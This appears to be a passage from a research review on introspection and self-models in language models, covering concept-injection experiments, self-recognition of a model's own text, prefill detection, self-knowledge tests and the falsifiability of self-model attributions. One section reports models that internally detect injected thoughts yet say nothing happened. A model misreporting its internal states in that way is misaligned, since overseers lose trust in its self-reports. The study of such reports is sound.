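*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models whose activations can be inspected. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. They named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9%, respectively. These percentages exclude incoherent responses, which strong injections often caused, so the rates over all trials are lower. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

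When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, common words, regardless of what the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

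- The researchers made the model say the concept word before the question, for example "Bread" instead of "Ok". This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. It caused no false alarms in control trials.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but with injections in the middle and later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
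- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, whereas right ones came after about 15 to 43, depending on the layer.

These results fit a model that detects a disturbance early and names the concept only if continued injection pushes it towards the word. Its self-variable would be something like "my processing is unusual", which is much narrower than the content of a thought. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people invent explanations for their own behaviour after the fact.

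Their control questions weaken even the narrower claim. For injections at many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in *another* model as in itself. The researchers therefore concentrated on layers where the two rates differed. At one such layer and strength, Qwen still answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected an injected thought. Choosing layers where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than in another model would exaggerate that difference, but the researchers did not use the hands and cow questions to choose layers.

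Lederman and Mahowald tentatively conclude that open models can introspect about their internal states. *Introspection or entropy?* reaches the opposite conclusion after testing whether injection also shifts open models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions. When Lederman and Mahowald ran their own version of that check, injection made "yes" less likely on unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain their results.

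### A prompt that produces the same oddity

If every trial is either normal or injected, "something injected a thought" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a condition, which they call "gaslight", in which a prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it. Nobody touches the activations directly. With only "injection" and "nothing" as options, the two accounts predict different answers:

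| What the report tracks | Ordinary prompt | Injection | Obsession prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything unusual | Nothing | Injection | Injection |
| Direct changes to the activations | Nothing | Injection | Nothing |

Much like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely gave false alarms on ordinary prompts and often detected real injections. But they also frequently classified the obsession prompt, which orders the model to be obsessed with something, as an injection. This alone is weak evidence against them, because such an order does put a thought into the model in an everyday sense, and neither answer option described it well.

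The researchers then gave the models a third option, manipulation through the text. Llama performed close to chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". Gemma 3 27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. These models may have a state that responds to irregularity from any source, much as a robot's distance reading changes when either the robot or the obstacle moves.

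Passing this test wouldn't establish second-order representation either, because an injection might leave a characteristic trace that a simple rule could detect. A model might also fail the test while accurately monitoring its own state, if it couldn't tell whether a prompt or a researcher had caused that state. The test shows only that these models' reports are not specific to interventions on their activations.

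Claude might do better than the models Singh and colleagues tested. In a separate experiment, Lindsey injected a word's pattern while the model read an unrelated sentence. When asked what word it was "thinking" about, the model could name the injected word and still copy out the sentence correctly. All the Claude models did this well above chance, so the injected word didn't simply replace the text. But Lindsey's questions specified whether to report a thought or the text, whereas the other models had to work out where an oddity came from. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody outside Anthropic can run their test on the model Lindsey used.

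### Signals that models don't report

Evidence also suggests that models detect injections more often than they report them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model wrote that nothing had happened. But when they read off the answer each layer favoured, they found a clear detection signal that weakened in the final layers.

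Accurate information about how a model could access its own earlier states raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, but raised false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. If the information had merely made the model more likely to say "yes", false alarms should have risen about as much. Answers to unrelated control questions also shifted less. The model must therefore have retained something that distinguished altered conversations from unaltered ones.

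The signal also contained information about the concept. Identifying one of the nine possible concepts perfectly would take log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and the researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits, about half. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes its own concept more probable, so "bread" may score highly without any recognition of the injection. But their own logit measurements point to suppressed detection. When their models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, before falling in later layers.

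*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of this suppression. Across varied prompts, the models detected injections at moderate rates with no false alarms, and did best when playing the Assistant character. When the researchers removed the activation patterns involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not included in the training, without increasing false alarms.

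The bias vector experiment is the most informative of these results. The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether an injection occurred. That information must already have been in the network, and the vector changed how the rest of the network used it. This is good evidence of a detection signal that nobody trained for, even though the vector itself required training. The result doesn't show what the signal is about, since false alarms on ordinary prompts don't reveal how the model would respond to an obsession prompt.

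Results after more extensive training are harder to interpret because the training can add a mechanism for the task. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model to detect injected concepts with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to improve identification, and neither kind of training helped much when the model had to control which concepts were active. If the training had produced a general model of the network's own processing, we would expect more transfer between these tasks.

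In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that rival accounts explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. Shiller also examines the relationship between accurate answers and a model's habit of denying that an AI has mental states.

Shiller's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection, so those who claim it does must rule out the alternatives. However, only developers can fully test the models most likely to introspect. The assumption is reasonable for second-order representation, for which there is still no direct evidence. The case for an internal signal that something is unusual is much stronger, and both the bias vector and the Qwen conversations support it.

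### How models react to their own text

Injection is artificial, but a language model routinely processes its own output, because it generates one word at a time and each word becomes part of the input for the next. In May 2026, G. and Lindsey published experiments on whether this changes how models process text. They measured the entropy of a model's next-word predictions, which is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one word and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability equally between two.

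When five chat models answered the same 20 prompts and read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This rules out the explanation that one model's answers were easier for every model to predict. Models with about 2 billion parameters did not have lower entropy on their own answers, while in models with about 70 billion the difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

A chat model doesn't need to practise on its own text to acquire this advantage. Training checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, showed no advantage before chat training. After the model was trained to imitate example answers, the advantage appeared, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. After further training on preferences between answers, it appeared wherever the text was placed. Neither stage trained the model on text it was generating at the time.

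Part of the explanation is surprise, which measures how unlikely the model considered the word that actually came next:

S = −ln p

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 50% and two others 25% each. The entropy is 1.04 nats. The likely word has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and each of the others has 1.39. If the model picks words at these rates, its average surprise is 1.04, the same as the entropy. If another writer picks the three words equally often, the average is 1.16. A model's own text therefore usually has a lower average surprise than someone else's, though another writer's text made up entirely of likely words would have a lower average still.

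G. and Lindsey found that surprise affects the next prediction approximately as follows:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here H is the entropy before the word, ΔH is the change in entropy after it, and a and β are fitted constants. The value of a was similar in all tested conditions. In web text, β was close to zero, so entropy fell only after an unusually predictable word. In chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after words that were as surprising as the model expected.

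Pushing the activations towards their average for low surprise made the next predictions more certain, and pushing them towards the average for high surprise made the predictions less certain. The intervention covered only ten contexts per condition, but the effect went in the predicted direction. The intervention changed the model's certainty, which isn't the same as changing a record of who wrote the text.

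Low surprise alone can't distinguish a model's own text from other text, because a famous speech that the model has memorised is also unsurprising. However, the activation direction that tracked surprise when the model read its own answers was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked surprise when it read answers from Qwen-2.5-3B. The reading model and the chat format were the same in both cases. The network therefore processes the two kinds of text differently, but the difference may come from style, since Qwen-2.5-3B is a much smaller model. A fairer test would use passages by other writers that match the model's own in style and in the predictability of each word.

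### Did you mean to say that?

Researchers can also write the start of a model's answer themselves, which they call a prefill. Lindsey gave a Claude model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it.

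Injecting the pattern after the forced answer didn't have this effect, so the model must have drawn on activations from before that answer. The experiment comes close to putting a false value into a record of what the model was about to say and testing whether the model uses it. Another possible explanation is that the injection made the original sentence seem to be about bread. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence under the same injection, which guards against the crudest version of this explanation. The injection may still have changed how the model understood the sentence in a subtler way.

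G. and Lindsey studied explicit recognition with pairs of requests, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". Chat models tended to choose the same food each time they received the open request, apparently before writing the first word. When the researchers started the answer with "Haggis is", Llama-3.1-70B usually reported that somebody had prefilled it. Its probability of saying so ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics.

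The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the open request with those for the specific one. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The same replacement could also cause the opposite error, making the model report a prefill when it had freely chosen another food. This worked for all eight topics they tried, although the best moment to make the replacement varied.

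They interpret the stored activations as the model's intention, but those activations also hold the request. A model that remembered the request as "Describe haggis" would find an answer about haggis suitable and an answer about pizza strange, without consulting any intention. This doesn't explain the results before the replacement, because haggis is a suitable answer to "Think of a food". The model might have compared haggis with the food it had settled on, or worked out again which foods it was likely to choose. An experimenter could separate an intention from the request by swapping activations between two differently worded open requests that lead the model to choose different foods.

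The explicit reports didn't depend on the surprise signal. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into the part along the surprise and entropy directions and the remainder. Only the remainder affected the report, and it reproduced the full effect. A probe for surprise would therefore reveal little about why a model reports that its answer was prefilled, even though surprise affects how it continues the text.

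### Stored self-descriptions

A model can also learn a fact about itself from text, as it learns the capital of France. "I am a language model" may be true of every model that outputs it, but the sentence doesn't come from a state that tracks what the system is. It resembles tacit fit, because the model would still output it if the fact changed.

The format of a conversation can change how a language model describes itself. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) compared eight open chat models with and without the chat template, the special markers that show who is speaking. With the template, the models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel". In three models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that controlled the disclaimers. Adding it without the template brought the disclaimers back, while adding a random direction of the same size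 had little effect. A researcher who compares self-reports across formats could therefore mistake an effect of the template for a difference in self-knowledge.

Facts that distinguish one model from another are a better test of self-knowledge than facts true of them all. In December 2026, Variengien asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026). The test left out the system prompt, the hidden instructions that normally contain this information. The models usually identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but did not know their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5.

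The models were also bad at estimating their own abilities. Recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 also gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If each model's estimate tracked its own ability, the estimates should have differed considerably.

Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model worked out when its training data ended and inferred that it must have been released later. Anyone who knew the date could make the same inference. Variengien suggests that the models' descriptions of themselves come more from text about earlier models than from their own performance, despite extensive training on difficult tasks. These were quick experiments, but it is striking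 that the models learned so little from testing themselves when the evidence was available.

Training a model to behave differently can also change how it describes itself. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision, and the models reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from text about earlier models. Singh and colleagues note that such reports may still come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens.

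To distinguish the two, an experimenter could freeze the model after this training and intervene to change how much one feature affects a decision. The model would then report the new weight if its report tracked the decision, and the old weight if it relied on a stored description.

Models may also track a fact about the current question while describing their general abilities poorly. The features for known and unknown names, for example, respond to the name in the current question. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports a related difference in ten models trained to predict their own accuracy. Their confidence tracked whether they would be right on questions similar to the training data, but in other subjects it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. A model that repeats the same mistake would therefore still report high confidence. The models learned to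 track consistency early in training and accuracy later, and only the ability to track consistency carried over to new subjects.

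## Whether the attribution can be refuted

If an experimenter probes one layer of a robot's policy for a record of its weak leg and finds nothing, someone who thinks the policy has a self-model can reply that the record is in another layer. If linear probes fail in every layer, the record may be encoded non-linearly. If a non-linear probe succeeds but changing the activations doesn't affect the robot's gait, the network may have a second copy of the record, or it may use the record only to decide how cautious to be.

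We can't simply forbid these replies, because each is true of some network. The bracket-matching networks, for example, used information about depth even though deleting it had almost no effect. But a defender could keep making such replies indefinitely, because nobody designed the implicit self-model and so no blueprint fixes where it is or what form it takes. A claim that fits every possible result gives us no information about the network. Several theorems also appear to guarantee that there is always a model to find, which would make this problem worse.

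### Good regulators

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well, as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature, must be a model of that system. If they were right, any robot that controlled its legs well would have a model of them, and nobody would need to run an experiment to find out whether it had one.

Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The proof also uses a very weak notion of a model. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as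 possible has a fixed response to each state. Conant and Ashby counted these responses as a model, even though the response could be the same in every state.

Virgo and colleagues prove a broader theorem in which an observer supplies the model. The observer first decides which situations count as good. They then choose a set R of good combinations of agent state and environment state that the system, once inside, never leaves. This gives the agent a "belief" for each of its internal states:

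ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

Here x is the agent's internal state, y is a state of the environment, and ψ(x) contains every environment state that R pairs with x. Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on below 22°C and keeps the room between 19°C and 25°C. The observer can interpret it as believing that the room is between 19°C and 22°C when the heater is on, and between 22°C and 25°C when it is off. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state that a careful reasoner would still consider possible.

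The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model and contrast it with the model of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They don't think we should necessarily take the doorstop's beliefs seriously. The doorstop has tacit fit at most, because its state can't vary with anything.

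Their theorem doesn't guarantee a self-model either. Even when an agent regulates itself, as an animal regulates its own temperature, the model is of its environment. But the observer also chooses where the agent ends. If we treat a robot's controller as the agent and the robot's legs as part of the environment, the controller has a "model" of the legs. Redrawing this boundary teaches us nothing new about the network. The claim that the controller has a model in this sense can't be refuted as long as the robot keeps walking.

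### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues' theorem is more informative because some agents don't meet its conditions. It covers agents that can achieve long sequences of goals almost as reliably as the best possible agent. An algorithm can use such an agent's choices alone to estimate the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues count a full set of these estimates as a world model.

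For example, suppose we want to know how likely a robot is to slip when it steps onto a ramp. We offer it two ways to succeed. It can turn left and then slip at most k times in its next 20 steps onto the ramp, or turn right and then slip more than k times. A capable robot will choose whichever is more likely. If it slips 30% of the time, the chance of more than 5 slips is 58% and the chance of at most 6 is 61%. The robot will turn right when k is 5 and left when k is 6. Because it switches at 6 out of 20, we estimate its chance of slipping at 30%.

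The error in the estimate p̂ of the true probability p has an upper limit:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the length of the longest goal sequences the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. When p is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the limit is 0.1 for sequences of 51 goals and 0.01 for sequences of 5,001. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

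*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random. These agents must have a δ below one half, because otherwise they could choose between the two options by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the result to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings, even if every state looks the same to them. After its first choice, such an agent can achieve these goals by moving at random, and it may achieve one without knowing that it has. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states of the world. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent might not need to know the probabilities, and the recovery could fail.

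These theorems don't show that the network has an internal state that represents the environment's probabilities. They apply to any sufficiently capable policy, however it works inside, so they would also apply to a table that listed the right move for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. Because the environment's probabilities never change, tacit fit would be enough.

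The theorem also leaves unclear whether the recovered model is a model of the agent. The chance of slipping depends on both the robot's feet and the ramp, and a single probability doesn't separate them. An experimenter could freeze the weights, let the robot walk on worn feet in one run and new feet in another, and then offer it the same choices about the same ramp. If its sensor readings when choosing were the same in both runs but its choices changed to suit its feet, its memory would have to contain information about the difference.

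### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Interventions seem to offer a way out, because they test what happens inside the network. But their results depend on how the experimenter translates between activations and variables. To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers look for a map φ that rewrites its activations h as the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from another input and translate back:

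h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

If the map is right, the network's new answer should match the algorithm's answer after the same replacement. The share of trials in which the two match is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

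- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences and digital pictures can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

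The first four assumptions are reasonable for most large networks. Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations. A complicated enough map can use that pattern to identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and supply activations that make the network produce it. The experimenter then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should name Juana. The algorithm's only variable records the order of the names. With a complex map, the alignment was near-perfect even for untrained models. In another task, a small network was given two pairs of items and had to distinguish cases where both pairs or neither pair matched from cases where only one did. Before the network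 was trained, the most complex map scored over 80%. These results go further than the proof, because the untrained networks couldn't do the tasks.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this problem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is good enough, even a rock or a wall carries out almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this conclusion by also requiring the causal relations to match. The new proof shows that this isn't enough unless the mapping is also restricted.

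Even an unrestricted map can't create information that the network doesn't have. If a network without memory receives the same sensor readings whether a leg is weak or sound, its activations are identical, and no map can distinguish the two cases. The attribution is harder to refute for networks with memory, because a complex map could use traces of past readings.

### Fixing the claim in advance

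*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists three requirements for a claim about a network to be falsifiable: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. The first prevents someone defending the claim from moving the self-model to another layer after a failed test, and the other two prevent them from loosening what counts as using the self-model. The experimenter must also choose the kind of map in advance.

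Allowing only linear maps works fairly well in the experiment with names. One of the models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout, including before training, whereas the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring the linear map. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

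Testing only linear maps could also miss a real variable. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols in a non-linear code, in which the direction of a pattern records the symbol and its size records the symbol's position. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a network stores a variable only non-linearly. Some reported a non-linear code for the board in a network trained on the game Othello, and others later found a linear one.

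The limit doesn't have to suit every network. If an experimenter claims that a policy has a linear record of its weak leg and the test fails, that claim is false. The experimenter can then propose a non-linear record, but that is a new claim that needs its own test, including a comparison with untrained networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

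In *MARTI-5*, Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025) use a fixed threshold to build an explicit self-model. Their program plays video games such as Pong and must identify which part of the screen it controls. For each candidate, it measures how much taking its own last action into account improves its prediction of what the candidate will do next. It rejects any candidate whose average gain is less than 1 bit, which corresponds to doubling the probability of what actually happens. This rule should accept the program's own racket and reject its opponent's. Researchers could apply a similar rule to candidates they find in a trained network.

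Experimenters should also test the map on new cases. A complex map that Sutter and colleagues trained failed on names that were not in its training data. If it had captured a general variable for the order of the names, it should have worked with any names. Their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough. In the robot's case, the experimenter could fit the map while the robot walks and test it while the robot jumps. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly warns against assigning a meaning to a component just because it is important for behaviour, a probe can read it, and the effects of removing it can be reversed. It recommends matched interventions to test the proposed role directly.

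### A world model that failed the test

The same worry applies to claims about implicit world models, and at least one such claim has failed a clear test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. One network, trained on shortest routes, almost always found the shortest route between two new points. Its next turn was nearly always legal, and a probe could usually read its current intersection from its activations. By the usual standards, it had learned a map of the city.

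Vafa and colleagues then tested two consequences of having a map. The network should allow the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. When two routes lead to different situations, it should distinguish the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Same situation treated alike | Differences recognised |
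|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Random routes | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The test of legal turns is weak because different situations often allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

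The missing map hurt the performance of the network trained on shortest routes. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a different legal one, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced. The first network's failure is more informative because the second network shows that it is possible to do well on this test.

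Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network trained on random routes had the right map and only made occasional slips. They added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors, then reconstructed one street map from these routes and another from the network's. The map from the randomly corrupted routes looked much more like Manhattan than the network's map, which had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets.

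Claiming that the map is in another layer doesn't help the defender either, since the new tests used only the network's output. The defender could still claim that the network has a partial map that works along common routes. This may be true, but it is a narrower claim, and it predicts the failures that Vafa and colleagues found after detours.

The same approach could test a self-model. A robot can learn from either walking or turning that its leg is weak. If it keeps a general record of the leg, its first jump should correct for the weakness in the same way in both cases.

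### Comparing the claim with a rival

A failed test is more convincing when a rival account predicts the result. In a second set of experiments, reported in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational forces that cause such orbits. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have learned easily from these examples.

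The model predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for formulas that matched its predictions in five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method could detect the law when a model had learned it.

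For Othello, the researchers tested the rival account that the networks track which moves are legal rather than the whole board. After further training on new tasks, the networks treated two different boards more alike if both allowed the same moves. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Anyone who claims that the network models the full board therefore has to explain why the rival account predicts its mistakes.

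These experiments test how a network learns a new task. They are evidence against the claim that the network draws on a general model when it learns, but they don't rule out every internal record of the board, because the network could contain a variable that the further training didn't use.

### How much a passed test should change our minds

Suppose we initially think a network is as likely as not to have a particular self-variable. Bayes' rule tells us how far a passed test should change this:

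odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with the variable / pass rate without it)

| Test | Networks with the variable that pass | Networks without it that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Strong | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

The weak test detects more of the networks that have the variable, but passing it provides almost no evidence because nearly all the other networks pass too. A network would have to pass 39 independent tests this weak to provide as much evidence as one pass on the strong test.

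A pass is weaker evidence if the defender can move the self-model from layer to layer. Suppose the network has 12 layers and the defender needs a pass in only one of them. If each layer without the variable has an independent 10% chance of passing the strong test, a network without the variable has a 72% chance of passing in at least one layer, compared with 94% for a network with the variable in one layer. A pass then raises the probability that the network has the variable from 50% to only 57%. The experimenter can still search all 12 layers, but has to use a stricter pass mark or confirm the result in a separately trained network.

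Researchers have to estimate the two pass rates, which they could do by running the test on networks trained to record the variable and on similar networks that never had a reason to record it. The first group may give too high a pass rate, because an explicit self-model is probably easier to find than an implicit one. Untrained networks are also a useful comparison. Sutter and colleagues' most complex maps scored almost perfectly on untrained language models, so a high score with such a map should hardly change our minds about a trained one.

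### What a negative result can rule out

No experiment can show that a network has no self-model of any kind in any layer. A negative result can rule out a claim that specifies a layer, a type of code and an effect size. Singh and colleagues' negative findings on introspection, for example, concern particular tests and models, and don't show that no language model can introspect.

In the vehicle example, setting the controller's record of the motor's strength to 0.8 should raise its command by 25%. Suppose the experimenter makes this change to the best linear candidate for that record in one layer, and the command rises by only 1% (95% confidence interval −2% to 4%). This is good evidence against a linear record in that layer that changes the command by more than 4%. It doesn't rule out a non-linear record, a copy in another layer, or a smaller effect.

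The defender can't keep claiming smaller effects without giving up the reason for attributing a self-model to the controller. The self-model was supposed to explain why the controller raises its command by 25% when the motor weakens. A record that changes the command by less than 4% can't explain that increase, even if the record exists. The defender therefore has to find a larger effect elsewhere or accept that something else produces most of the correction.

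Negative results also need a check that the method works. If an intervention succeeds in a controller known to keep a record of its motor's strength, its failure in another controller is much stronger evidence that the second keeps no such record. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers state the scope of their claims, the uncertainty, and how much of the system's behaviour even the best explanation leaves unexplained. It admits that this doesn't stop anyone from choosing a framework that favours their preferred explanation, which is another reason to choose the framework before the experiment.

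### Prediction or an internal cause

The disagreement is partly about what would make the attribution true. For an instrumentalist, a network has a self-model if describing it that way best predicts its behaviour. A realist also requires something inside the network that matches the description and causes the behaviour. Virgo and colleagues, drawing on Dennett, take a position close to instrumentalism. They hold that a model belongs partly to the observer, although the patterns that make the observer's interpretation possible are real.

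A description that predicts better can refute the instrumentalist's claim. But several descriptions may predict ordinary behaviour equally well, as with the chess programs that bring their queens out early. Richens and colleagues give the more extreme example of an agent that chooses every action at random. Even for this agent, there may be beliefs and preferences that would make its choices the best ones, though it needn't have learned anything about the world.

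Geiger and colleagues defend a view closer to realism, on which a network carries out a computation if its causal structure matches that of the computation under a suitable translation. Evans and Davies similarly looked for a common cause behind a speaker's understanding of different sentences. But someone still has to decide which translations are suitable.

Realists also need a way to identify mistakes. Suppose a robot's internal state usually responds to a weak leg but sometimes responds to a wet floor. We could call it a record of the leg that is sometimes wrong, or a perfectly accurate record of "weak leg or wet floor". The second description fits the state's behaviour better, but it turns every mistake into a correct response. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the first. The rest of the system may treat the response to the wet floor as an error and correct it, or the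 simpler description may lead to better predictions in general. Realists therefore also rely partly on prediction.

The two views differ much less if the predictions include the results of interventions. If the vehicle's controller has a record of the motor's strength, falsifying that record should change the controller's commands by a predictable amount. A description based only on normal driving doesn't predict this change. To predict it, an instrumentalist needs to describe the internal state that produces it, which is what the realist was looking for. They may still disagree about two descriptions that no possible experiment could distinguish, but that disagreement doesn't affect what to test.

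Richens and colleagues warn that interventions can involve circular reasoning, because researchers who assume that an agent will respond sensibly to a change in its world model have already assumed that it has one. This problem is serious when researchers train a map until the agent gives the expected responses, as the experiments on untrained networks show. It is less serious when they fix the map before measuring the response, because the intervention can then fail, as it did in the final layers of Huang and Chang's shape-counting network.
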